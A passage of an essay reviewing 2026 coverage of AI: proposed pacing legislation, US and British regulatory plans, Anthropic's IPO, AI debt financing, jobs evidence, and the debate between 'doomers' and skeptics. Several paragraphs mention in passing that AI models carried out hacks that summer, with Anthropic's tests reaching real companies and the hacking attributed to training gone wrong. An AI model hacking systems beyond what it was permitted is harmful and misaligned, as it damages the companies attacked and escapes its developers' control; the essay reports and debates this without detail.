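Amodei called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

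David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would write rules to suit themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A company worth over a trillion dollars can afford a department of risk assessors more easily than a startup can. But the waiting period would apply to companies with a much stronger model ready, which in practice means Anthropic and its largest rivals.

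Bills in Congress differ widely in how far they would restrict AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in July, days after the Hugging Face attack became public. According to Hashim in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, it sorts AI companies into tiers and overrides fewer state laws than an earlier draft. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and to pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) criticizes the bill as too broad. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban, covering AI that builds better AI.

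Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement first. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Even countries that dislike binding rules might sign principles like these, but a company under pressure from a rival might ignore them.

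### Money and jobs

On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. The shares closed the day up 17%, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That valuation implies about 18 billion shares in total, so the public had bought only around 5% of the company. When so few shares trade, modest buying or selling can move the price a lot. The price fell below $83 within a week but was about 45% above $83 by 4 December.

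The Bank of England is more worried about debt. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank finds AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales then look like outside demand, and if the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a customer.

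Jobs appear on the list only as something people fear. The evidence was mixed when the editors were choosing the entries. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the US labor market as a whole. The two results are compatible because young people in those occupations are a small part of the workforce. An entry on jobs could have explained this, and the subject affects more readers directly than world models do.

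The newsroom had partly filled these gaps in January. MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) included hyperscale data centers, which most of the borrowed money pays for, and generative coding, the clearest case of AI doing skilled work. It also included mechanistic interpretability, which might one day let developers see that a model is about to misbehave. The AI team's separate list of predictions for 2026 included another year of fighting over US regulation. But the interpretability entry did not cover the debate about whether to stop building models, and neither January list prepared readers for the summer's break-ins.

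### From correcting hype to taking warnings seriously

The magazine's 2025 series *Hype Correction* set out to reset expectations of AI after years of extravagant promises. This skepticism may help explain why the April list included no warnings from inside the industry, although there had been some. According to Fortune (2026), Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February, writing that "the world is in peril". His post drew about a million views in two days. In September, after the summer's hacks, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a similar warning, which drew more than 100 million views within days.

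By then the magazine's own reporters were taking the subject more seriously. In *The AI industry has taken a doomer turn. What now?* (2026), Heaven notes how unlikely it was that Altman, Musk and Hassabis would all back Amodei's call, since Musk and Altman had been attacking each other in court a few months earlier. Heaven remains skeptical of their reasons, attributing the hacking to training that had gone wrong rather than to models being too clever, and arguing that a slowdown would mostly give the companies time to fix problems they had created.

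Four days later the magazine answered subscribers' questions in *Could AI really kill us all?* (2026). Huckins thought it unlikely, but found the "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, unsettlingly accurate about AI's abilities and about how hard it is to make AI behave as people want. This was a real change for a newsroom that had been correcting hype the year before, though it falls well short of agreeing with the doomers.

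The magazine also published the opposite view. Timnit Gebru, who founded an independent AI research institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued in *Don’t be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026) that the hacks were security failures and that the mathematical results were less novel than they looked. They think talk of "rogue models" helps companies by making the product sound powerful and by shifting the blame onto it. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) calls doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin", since both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.

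This charge now looks wrong about mathematics. Gebru and Bender made it in September, before the proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. A proof checker gives the same result no matter who is advertising the proof, and the Unique Games proof also used a new method. It is still fair to ask, separately from this charge, how much credit people deserve for some of these results.

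Their point about blame holds up much better. Anthropic's tests reached real companies because a company had made a configuration mistake. California took a similar view in November when it sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable. People can also blame the company without believing that its warnings are a sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, thinks the insiders sincerely believe what they say about superintelligence, but that nobody else has to believe it.

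Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results can be checked and open-ended ones. Much of the year's evidence fits this. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that two new models did no better than chance at choosing between research proposals.

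Their argument about pace applies better to hospitals and banks than to criminals, who don't have to go through procurement or safety reviews. Attackers adopted automated hacking tools within months, while many of their targets were still installing old updates. Kapoor and his co-authors partly answer this by calling society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks, but building that resilience depends on the same slow organizations.
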